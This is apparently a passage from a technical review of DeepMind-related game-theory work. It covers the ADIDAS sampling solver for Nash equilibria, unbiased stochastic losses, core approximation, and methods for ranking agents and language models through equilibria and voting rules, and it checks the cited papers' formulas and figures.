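Step 3 treats the game as a polymatrix game, in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate two-player games against each other player. The approximation changes as the strategies change, because the other players' drawn actions change with them. It also reduces the number of payoffs needed. Seven players with 21 actions each form 42 ordered pairs, with 441 payoffs per pair, so one step needs 18,522 payoffs. The paper rounds the general formula up to (*nm*)².

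| Method | Payoffs looked up | 7 players, 21 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Classical solvers | *nmⁿ* | 12.6 billion |
| No-regret algorithms, *T* steps | *Tnm* | 147 per step |
| ADIDAS, *T* steps | *T*(*nm*)² | 21,609 per step |

By this count, ADIDAS can take about 580,000 steps before it has looked up as many payoffs as the full table holds. With four players and 66 actions, it reaches that point after only about 1,100 steps, so the reduction in lookups depends mostly on the number of players.

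### What goes wrong with samples

Gemp and colleagues use a small game to show how sampling causes errors in a program that computes best responses. Player 1 has three actions, and player 2 chooses between two columns by tossing a coin.

| Player 1's action | Column 1 | Column 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

The best response is action 1. But a program that draws a single column and responds to it picks action 2 if it draws column 1 and action 3 if it draws column 2. It never picks action 1, however many times it repeats the draw, so the error is a bias and doesn't average out.

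Softened responses reduce the problem. At temperature 1, the average of the responses to the two columns is about (0.26, 0.37, 0.37), so action 1 gets some weight. At temperature 10 it is about (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). The preprint and the AAMAS version both give (0.42, 0.29, 0.29) for temperature 10, which must be a mistake, since no temperature raises the probability of action 1 above 0.35. The correct figures still support the argument. A softened response to the true averages would give action 1 a probability of 0.45 at temperature 1 and 0.34 at temperature 10, so the bias is large at temperature 1 and almost gone at temperature 10. But ADIDAS has to lower the temperature to reach a Nash equilibrium, and the bias returns as it does.

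The second remedy is to respond to a running average of past payoffs instead of the latest sample. In the example, the average over many draws approaches (0, −0.5, −0.5), and the best response to that is action 1. The method assumes that strategies change slowly, because the older payoffs come from games against older strategies. The paper prints the update as

*yᵢ* ← *yᵢ* − max(1/*t*, η)(*gᵢ* − *yᵢ*),

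where *yᵢ* is the running average, *gᵢ* the new estimate, *t* the step number and η a fixed rate. The sign is wrong. If the average is 0, the new payoff is 1 and the rate is 0.1, this formula gives −0.1, further from the new payoff than before. The Python code in the paper's appendix computes the gradient as *yᵢ* − *gᵢ*, and a descent step along it gives +0.1, as it should. The slip seems to affect only the printed formula.

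### What the authors proved

The convergence theorem in the ADIDAS paper covers a simpler algorithm that has the whole payoff table and computes exact gradients. It rests on four assumptions:

- The path of QREs has no branches.
- The temperature falls all the way along the path and never has to rise.
- When 1/τ changes, the QRE moves by at most σ times the change.
- Gradient descent finds each QRE from any starting point within a distance *r*.

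The proof works one temperature at a time. Suppose the algorithm has come within ε of the current QRE, and the next QRE is at most *r* − ε from the current one. The algorithm is then within *r* of the next QRE, and descent will find it. To keep the next QRE that close, each increase in 1/τ must be at most (*r* − ε)/σ. (The paper has σ(*r* − ε), which doesn't follow from its third assumption.) The second assumption rules out a fair number of games, since the economist Theodore Turocy had shown that even in typical games, staying on the path may require raising the temperature for a while.

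The theorem does not cover ADIDAS. The algorithm's gradients are biased, and each halving of the temperature τ doubles 1/τ, so the increases in 1/τ soon exceed any fixed limit. The authors sketch an argument, but not a rigorous proof, that ADIDAS would reach the limiting logit equilibrium with unlimited samples and ever smaller changes in temperature. Their table comparing solvers still lists "Yes" for ADIDAS under convergence to Nash, with a note referring readers to the limitations.

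### How it did in tests

The main speed test used a game of Colonel Blotto with four players, ten coins and three fields, which gives each player 66 ways to divide the coins. The Govindan-Wilson method, a leading classical solver, would have taken an estimated 53,000 hours, or about six years. The researchers also tried six solvers from Gambit, a standard software package for game theory, and none found a symmetric equilibrium within an hour. One found asymmetric equilibria, in which two players put all their coins on the same field and the other two take a field each. Gambit's logit solver, which follows the same path of QREs with exact payoffs, took 101 minutes to reach an ADI of 0.066, while ADIDAS got below that in about three minutes.

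The logit solver was at a disadvantage here. Gemp and colleagues ran it only down to temperature 1, where the target is still a QRE and not a Nash equilibrium, and its original tests used much smaller games. They also tried many settings for ADIDAS, including five learning rates and two ADI thresholds, and reported averages over ten runs with the best settings. The three-minute runtime doesn't include this search, though the researchers argue, reasonably, that users could run many settings in parallel.

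The other competitors were regret matching (used in SearchBot) and follow-the-regularised-leader (FTRL). Both are no-regret algorithms, which drive a player's average regret towards zero. They sometimes reached a low ADI quickly in Blotto. In a ten-player game about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, regret matching found the same equilibrium as ADIDAS, but much faster.

Two other games gave the opposite result. The first was a two-player game with three actions, modified from one by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. At its equilibrium, players choose every action with equal probability. ADIDAS normally starts there, so the researchers started all the algorithms from randomly chosen strategies instead. Regret matching stalled or diverged, FTRL made some progress, and ADIDAS lowered the ADI substantially. The second was D7, a six-player game with five actions from the GAMUT library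 of test games. In D7, regret matching diverged and FTRL stalled, while ADIDAS again made progress.

On D7, ADIDAS reduced the ADI only a little with one sample per step and a running average, and reduced it further with 1,000 samples per step. But 1,000 samples require 750,000 payoffs, and the full table for D7 has only 93,750, so sampling saves nothing in a game of that size.

Gemp and colleagues conclude that ADIDAS is the only practical method for games with many players and many actions when nothing else is known about the game. They rule out each alternative because it fails on some games, but the alternatives fail on different kinds of games. Classical solvers failed on Blotto, where no-regret algorithms often did well, and no-regret algorithms failed on two games with small payoff tables. The tests support ADIDAS as the most dependable choice across the set, but they don't include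 a game that was too large for the classical solvers and on which the no-regret algorithms also failed. The largest tests, on meta-games between Diplomacy agents, belong with the work on ranking.

### A loss function without the bias

The ADI is hard to estimate from samples because it contains a maximum. At the drivers' randomised equilibrium, nobody can gain by deviating. But a driver who saw the other's choice each morning would always take the free road and average 4/3 instead of 2/3. An estimate based on single samples picks the best reply to each sampled choice, as that driver would, so it gives a gain of 2/3 per driver when the true gain is zero. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras found this problem in every earlier loss function they examined, including the ADI, and proposed one that avoids it in *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games via Stochastic Optimization* (2023; presented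 at ICLR 2024). Bachrach was not a co-author.

Their loss uses the fact that if a player gives every action some probability at an equilibrium, all those actions must pay the same. Subtracting the mean from the player's list of payoffs then leaves only zeros. The loss adds up the squares of whatever is left:

*L*(*x*) = Σₖ ηₖ ‖*gₖ* − mean(*gₖ*)‖²,

where ηₖ is a positive weight. The paper calls the vector inside the bars the projected gradient. Subtracting a mean causes no bias, but squaring does, because the average of a square is not the square of the average. The solution is to draw two independent samples and multiply them together instead of squaring one.

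The three-action game above shows that this works. With the mean removed, player 1's payoffs are (1/3, 4/3, −5/3) in column 1 and (1/3, −5/3, 4/3) in column 2. Multiplying two draws entry by entry and adding the products gives 4.67 if the columns match and −4.33 if they differ. Each case happens half the time, so the average is 0.17, which equals the loss for the true average payoffs. But every estimate is off by 4.5, so the program has to average many of them.

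The formula misses equilibria in which some actions have zero probability, because unused actions may have lower payoffs. Gemp, Marris and Piliouras cover these equilibria by adding the same bonus for randomness that ADIDAS uses. The bonus depends only on a player's own strategy, which is known, so it adds no bias, but it does add an error. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the bound on how much any player can gain by deviating includes the temperature τ times the logarithm of the number of outcomes. For seven players with 21 actions each, this term is 21.3τ, so τ would have to be below 0.0005 to bring it under 0.01.

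The researchers tested ordinary stochastic gradient descent on this loss, at temperature zero, against ADIDAS, regret matching and FTRL in four games from the ADIDAS paper. Gradient descent did especially well on the modified Shapley game, where the loss has a simple bowl shape. In the two Blotto games it reached low but nonzero exploitability (here, the most any one player can gain by deviating). The researchers attribute this to saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. Removing the bias therefore improved results in some games, but the shape of the loss became the main obstacle in others.

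They also gave a method with a proven rate of convergence to equilibrium, provided that the QREs are isolated from one another in a certain sense. It divides the space of strategies into cells and samples the promising ones more finely. The rate is polynomial in the number of samples *T*, but the exponent depends on the size of the game. With seven players and 21 actions, the error shrinks roughly as *T* to the power −1/151, so halving it would take about 2¹⁵¹ times as many samples. They demonstrated the method on a seven-player game with two actions, where symmetry left only one probability to find.

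Later work reduced this noise. *Reducing Variance of Stochastic Optimization for Approximating Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Nash Advantage Loss, which is also unbiased. *Tree-Based Stochastic Optimization for Solving Large-Scale Urban Network Security Games* (2025) explains that this loss needs only one random variable per estimate, so it avoids multiplying one noisy sample by another. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, the variance of the estimated loss fell by several orders of magnitude and the algorithm converged much faster than its competitors. Nanjing University's *Research Update (XVI)* puts the largest reductions at six orders of magnitude.

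Another way to avoid the bias is to keep the ADI and compute best responses exactly. Ganzfried (2026), in *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, used linear programming to do this for a three-player version of poker with five cards. Minimising the sum of the players' gains from deviating reduced the largest single gain to 0.0016, while minimising the largest gain directly left it at 0.0236. This supports ADIDAS's use of a sum, although Ganzfried did not test ADIDAS and the new method has no guarantee of convergence either.

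### Sampling coalitions

Bachrach was also the last author of a paper that applies sampling to cooperative games, in which groups of players earn a joint payoff and must divide it. Gemp, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling*, study the core, the set of divisions that no coalition would reject because each coalition receives at least what it could earn alone. The core can be empty. For example, if any two of three players can earn 1 together, and all three can also earn 1, every division leaves some pair with less than 1. The least core allows the smallest shortfall that makes a division possible, which in this case is 1/3, with equal shares. A game with 100 players has 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions to check, so an earlier method samples some of them and solves a linear program. The new algorithm, Core Lagrangian, instead repeatedly draws a batch of coalitions,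 shifts payoff towards the members of those that receive too little, and adjusts the shortfall it allows. Unlike the search for a Nash equilibrium, this problem is convex, and Gemp and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*T*. They compared the two methods on 2,500 random voting games with 100 players, giving both the same running time and measuring the largest shortfall among 50,000 sampled coalitions. Core Lagrangian did significantly better overall, but the linear program sometimes did better when the votes needed to pass a motion were close to half the expected total.

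## Ranking agents when results depend on who else plays

The simplest way to rank a group of agents is to let them all play each other and average each agent's scores, but the average depends on who is in the group. Suppose three people play rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1. One always picks rock, one always picks paper and one always picks scissors, so each averages zero. If another player who always picks rock joins, paper takes the lead and scissors falls to last place, although none of the original players has changed how they play.

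| Average score against everyone, self included | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One player of each kind | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rocks, one paper, one scissors | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

Elo, the rating system used in chess, has a similar weakness. It gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference between two players' numbers. Lanctot, Larson, Bachrach and colleagues (2023) show in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that Elo rates rock, paper and scissors equally and so treats every match as a coin toss. Adding copies of a player also distorts its predictions. In one of their examples, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

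### Ranking by equilibrium

An alternative is to treat the agents as actions in a meta-game, find a Nash equilibrium, and rank the agents by their probabilities in it. An agent ranks highly if players who expect everyone else to choose well would often choose it. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium probability of each choice is 1/3. If a second rock player is added, paper and scissors stay at 1/3 each, and the two rock players share the remaining 1/3.

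The equilibrium has to be symmetric, meaning that all players use the same probabilities. The two drivers from the first section show why. If driver 1 always takes the bridge and driver 2 always takes the tunnel, their strategies give opposite rankings of the two routes. The randomised equilibrium, in which both usually take the bridge, gives a single ranking. A seven-player game could produce seven conflicting rankings. In the Diplomacy meta-games, the researchers assigned countries at random, which made the players interchangeable and guaranteed that a symmetric equilibrium existed.

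Anthony and colleagues used this method to check whether training had produced steady progress or had cycled between strategies. They computed a quantal response equilibrium for the earliest checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved during training, then recomputed it as they added later checkpoints one at a time. The newest checkpoint consistently received most of the probability, even with iterated best response, which trains each agent only against its immediate predecessor.

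They also simplified the meta-game to two players, one choosing an agent for a single country and the other choosing an agent for the remaining six. Nearly every checkpoint beat all earlier ones. In the FPPI-2 run, however, checkpoint 4 beat its predecessors, but later checkpoints beat it by a wider margin than they beat those predecessors. It had apparently learned a style that worked against older agents but was easy to exploit.

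### The tests with 5 and 21 bots

Gemp and colleagues then used ADIDAS, their sampling solver, to rank checkpoints from a Diplomacy training run. When players are interchangeable, all that matters is how many of them choose each bot. Seven players choosing among five bots can form 330 line-ups, which Gemp and colleagues count as the distinct entries in the payoff table. With 21 bots, there are 888,030 line-ups.

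Each entry is a win rate, which researchers can only estimate by playing the same line-up repeatedly. For five bots, Gemp and colleagues calculate that keeping the error to at most 0.01 with 95% probability takes more than 223 games per line-up, or over 73,000 in total. For 21 bots, they accept an error of 0.015, which they estimate requires about 150 games per line-up, or over 100 million in total.

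These requirements look far too low. The paper cites Chebyshev's inequality, which says that the chance of an error larger than ε after *N* games is at most *p*(1 − *p*)/(*N*ε²), where *p* is the true win rate. For a win rate of 1/7, an error of 0.01 requires about 24,500 games, and 223 games guarantee only an error of about 0.1. Filling in the 21-bot table to the stated precision would therefore take billions of games. The published figures fit a formula that divides by ε instead of ε².

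In the five-bot test, ADIDAS brought the ADI close to zero in under 7,000 steps, with 50 samples of play per step. That is up to 350,000 samples, about five times the 73,000 games budgeted for the whole table, so sampling did not reduce the amount of play needed at this size.

ADIDAS saved work in the 21-bot test. A variant with a different bonus for randomness brought the estimated ADI below 0.03 in under 100 steps. Each step used ten samples of play, each sample required at most 21² = 441 entries, and the researchers played each game seven times. That makes about 441,000 lookups and 3.1 million games, which agrees with the paper's statement that ADIDAS needed less than 2.5% of the games for the full table. Since the number of lookups is half the number of entries in the table, most of the saving came from playing each line-up seven times instead of 150 and letting the algorithm average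 out the noise.

Playing the games took far more computing than finding the equilibrium. One processor updated the strategies, while 1,000 workers with four processors each played Diplomacy, one game per worker at a time. A game took between three minutes and three hours. Even at three minutes each, three million games would take the workers six days, and all 133 million nine months.

As the authors expected, later checkpoints received more probability. This is a useful check on both the solver and the training, because training order roughly predicts how the checkpoints should rank. The result gives little evidence of how good the bots are, because they all came from the same training run and the meta-game didn't include humans, DipNet or SearchBot. As the comparison of training variants showed, agents that do well against other new agents may have no advantage against DipNet.

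### Weaknesses of equilibrium rankings

An equilibrium often gives many agents a probability of zero, which leaves them all tied for last. If one agent beats every other agent, it gets all the probability, and the runner-up gets zero, the same as an agent that moves at random.

The ranking also depends on which equilibrium the solver finds. ADIDAS is designed to find the limiting logit equilibrium, but bots 10 and 20 swapped places in the ranking as it approached that equilibrium in the five-bot test. A version without the bonus for randomness settled at a point that was not an equilibrium.

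Identical agents also distort a ranking by probability. If two identical rock players each get probability 1/6, both rank below paper, although rock is as good as paper. Adding the copies' probabilities together solves this, but neighbouring checkpoints of a training run are only near-copies, and there is no obvious rule for when to add their probabilities.

Nash averaging, an older DeepMind method, ranks agents by their expected payoff against the equilibrium instead of by their probability. This separates agents with zero probability but gives every agent with positive probability the same score. Lanctot and colleagues tried it on eight agents and 54 Atari video games, treating evaluation as a contest between a player who picks an agent and an opponent who picks the game. Four agents tied for first place, and the opponent used only four of the 54 games. When the researchers added human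 scores and an agent that plays at random, they got a different four-way tie based on four games, only one of which had been used before.

The survey by Gemp and colleagues describes two alternatives that also work with many players. One extends Nash averaging by rating each agent on its payoff gradient, which is what a player would earn by choosing that agent while everyone else plays the equilibrium. The other, α-Rank, uses the survey's evolutionary solution concept to rank combinations of strategies by how often they occur in the long run.

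### Treating games as voters

Lanctot, Larson, Bachrach and their co-authors proposed a different approach, which they call Voting-as-Evaluation. Each task or game acts as a voter, whose ballot lists the agents from best to worst, and a voting rule combines the ballots. The method uses only the order of the agents on each ballot, so it can combine a race time with a basketball score without converting them to a common scale. The researchers looked for rules with three properties:

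- **Condorcet consistency:** an agent that beats every other agent in head-to-head comparisons, called a Condorcet winner, comes first.
- **Clone consistency:** adding near-copies of an agent doesn't change the ranking.
- **Population consistency:** if two separate sets of tasks agree on a winner, the combined set has the same winner.

Their main example is an imaginary pentathlon with three agents and five events:

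| Number of events | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 2 | C, A, B |
| 1 | B, C, A |

C finishes ahead of A in three of the five events and ahead of B in three, so C is the Condorcet winner. But A finishes ahead of B in four events and ahead of C in two, so A and C each win six of their ten comparisons and Elo rates them equally. Plurality voting, which counts first places, also ties them at two each.

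No deterministic voting rule can be both Condorcet consistent and population consistent. Bachrach and his co-authors favour maximal lotteries, which satisfy all three properties by assigning probabilities to the agents instead of picking a fixed winner. The lottery is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two imaginary players each name an agent, and each player's payoff is the number of ballots that prefer their agent minus the number that prefer the other. In the pentathlon, naming C beats naming A or B by one vote, so C gets all the probability.

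The method still computes an equilibrium, but in a two-player zero-sum game, which is much easier to solve. For 21 Diplomacy bots, the table would have 441 vote margins, regardless of how many players the original game has. To distinguish between agents with zero probability, the method removes the winners and repeats the calculation with the rest.

On the Atari data, Rainbow ranked first under all nine voting rules, and adding the human and random players left the order of the original eight agents almost unchanged. On AgentBench, which tests language models as agents on eight tasks, GPT-4 ranked first under every voting rule. Nash averaging tied GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo because it put 86.5% of the weight on online shopping, the only task GPT-4 didn't win.

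The largest test used 31,049 human games of Diplomacy by 52,958 players. A full payoff table for that many players would have roughly 10³⁴ entries. The researchers built rankings from 28,049 games and used them to predict the finishing order in the other 3,000, repeating this for 50 random splits. Copeland's rule, which scores players by their head-to-head victories, made the fewest errors and did significantly better than Elo. Borda's rule, which gives points for each place on a ballot, did significantly worse than Elo.

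### Soft Condorcet Optimization

The voting rules that need the most computation become impractical with so many players. The Kemeny-Young rule, for example, picks the ranking that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairs of agents. In the pentathlon that ranking is C, A, B. It disagrees with the first ballot on two pairs, the second on one, the two identical ballots on none and the last on two, for a total of five. But with 16 agents there are already 16!, or about 21 trillion, possible rankings.

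Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, replace the search through rankings with gradient descent on ratings. Bachrach, by then at Meta, had worked on the paper while at DeepMind, and it appeared at AAMAS 2025. Each agent *a* has a rating θₐ, and the loss is

*L*(θ) = Σ 1/(1 + exp((θₐ − θ_b)/*s*)),

summed over every ballot and every pair in which the ballot places *a* above *b*. The constant *s* sets how gradual the change from 0 to 1 is. A pair adds almost nothing if *a*'s rating is well above *b*'s, and almost 1 if it is well below. With *s* = 1 and ratings of 20, 10 and 30 for A, B and C, the loss for the pentathlon is almost exactly five, the number of disagreements.

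No single upset can add more than 1 to this loss, whereas Elo's penalty for an upset keeps growing with the rating gap. Suppose two ballots rank the agents A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins six. Elo therefore puts A first, although most ballots rank C above A, while Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO) puts C first.

The authors prove that this always happens at the lowest possible loss. For a Condorcet winner *c* and any rival *b*, the two agents' contribution to the loss is a constant plus *c*'s vote margin over *b* times 1/(1 + exp((θ_c − θ_b)/*s*)). The margin is positive, so raising *c*'s rating always lowers the loss, and the best solution gives *c* the highest rating allowed. Gradient descent may not find that solution, because the loss is not convex. A convex alternative, the Fenchel-Young loss, guarantees convergence but can rank the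 wrong agent first, as it does in the five-ballot example.

Gradient descent usually worked in practice. The researchers tested it on 12,680 sets of ballots from PrefLib, an archive of real preference data. When a Condorcet winner existed, the method ranked it first between 92% and 100% of the time in the groups with up to 500 alternatives, but only 56% of the time above 500. On the 865 sets small enough for Kemeny-Young, the two methods ordered at most 4.3% of pairs differently on average.

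SCO was also the most accurate method in simulated four-player tournaments when at least 59% of the possible pairs of agents had never met. On the human Diplomacy games, its rankings got 8.10 of the 21 pairs per game wrong, or 8.05 with the Fenchel-Young loss. Elo and Copeland's rule both got 8.34 wrong, compared with 10.5 for random guessing, so Copeland's earlier advantage over Elo disappeared in this slightly different test. SCO raised the share of correct predictions from about 60% to 62%, but this slightly overstates its accuracy because the reported errors are the lowest points on curves that rose again with further training.

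### What voting gives up

Voting ignores the size of a win. An agent that narrowly wins three tasks and fails badly at two beats a rival that is decent at all five. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that their method may discard useful information in the scores.

Voting summarises who finished ahead of whom in the available games, whereas an equilibrium accounts for how opponents may switch to whichever agents do best against one's own. The equilibrium is therefore the relevant guide for choosing an agent to enter in a competition, provided that the pool contains the agents rivals might choose.

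The two approaches also treat repeated tasks differently. Under voting, ten copies of a task get ten votes. The 2023 voting paper presents this as an advantage, because evaluators can give more weight to the tasks they care about. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) describe it as a flaw in public leaderboards, where anyone can submit prompts and similar ones may recur. Marc Lanctot is an author of both papers. The disagreement is largely about who chooses the tasks, since repetition is a sensible way to express priorities when the evaluator controls the list but can distort the result when strangers do.

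### Equilibrium ratings for language models

Liu and colleagues evaluate language models with a three-player game. One player picks a prompt, and two others, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model to answer it. The king scores up to 1 if a judge prefers the king's answer, and as low as −1 if the judge prefers the rebel's. The rebel gets the opposite score, except that it always gets −1 for picking the same model as the king. The prompt player scores more the further apart the two answers are, which rewards prompts that distinguish between models.

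The researchers rate each model by what the king would gain or lose by switching to it while the other players keep to the equilibrium, rather than by the model's probability. This separates models with zero probability and gives identical copies the same rating. Models can still tie, as the top three did for first place with a coarse correlated equilibrium.

The new method chooses a Nash equilibrium by following a path like the one in ADIDAS, but from a different starting point. ADIDAS starts with equal probability on every action, so a player who has action A and nine copies of B begins with 90% on the copies of B. The new method measures how similar the actions' payoffs are and starts with 50% on A and 50% split among the copies of B.

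The main test used 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. The equilibrium and Elo rankings were similar until the researchers added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 extra prompts, its Elo rank fell sharply, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even with 500. The test shows that the equilibrium ratings resist duplicates, but not that they are right, since the top-ranked model was also the judge. The researchers warn that judges may favour their own answers and caution against reading the results as an objective ranking. They also found that a small set of prompts largely determined the ratings, which is close to a criticism of Nash averaging made in the voting paper.

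Both approaches remained in use in 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, describes a public platform on which language models play games against each other. Its chess leaderboard uses Elo, while its leaderboard for Werewolf, a many-player game of hidden roles, uses an "Equilibrium Rating". *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two approaches to rank game-playing programs. α-Rank orders the programs within each game, and SCO then merges these orders, as ballots, into a single ranking. One evaluation used 19 games and another used 360.
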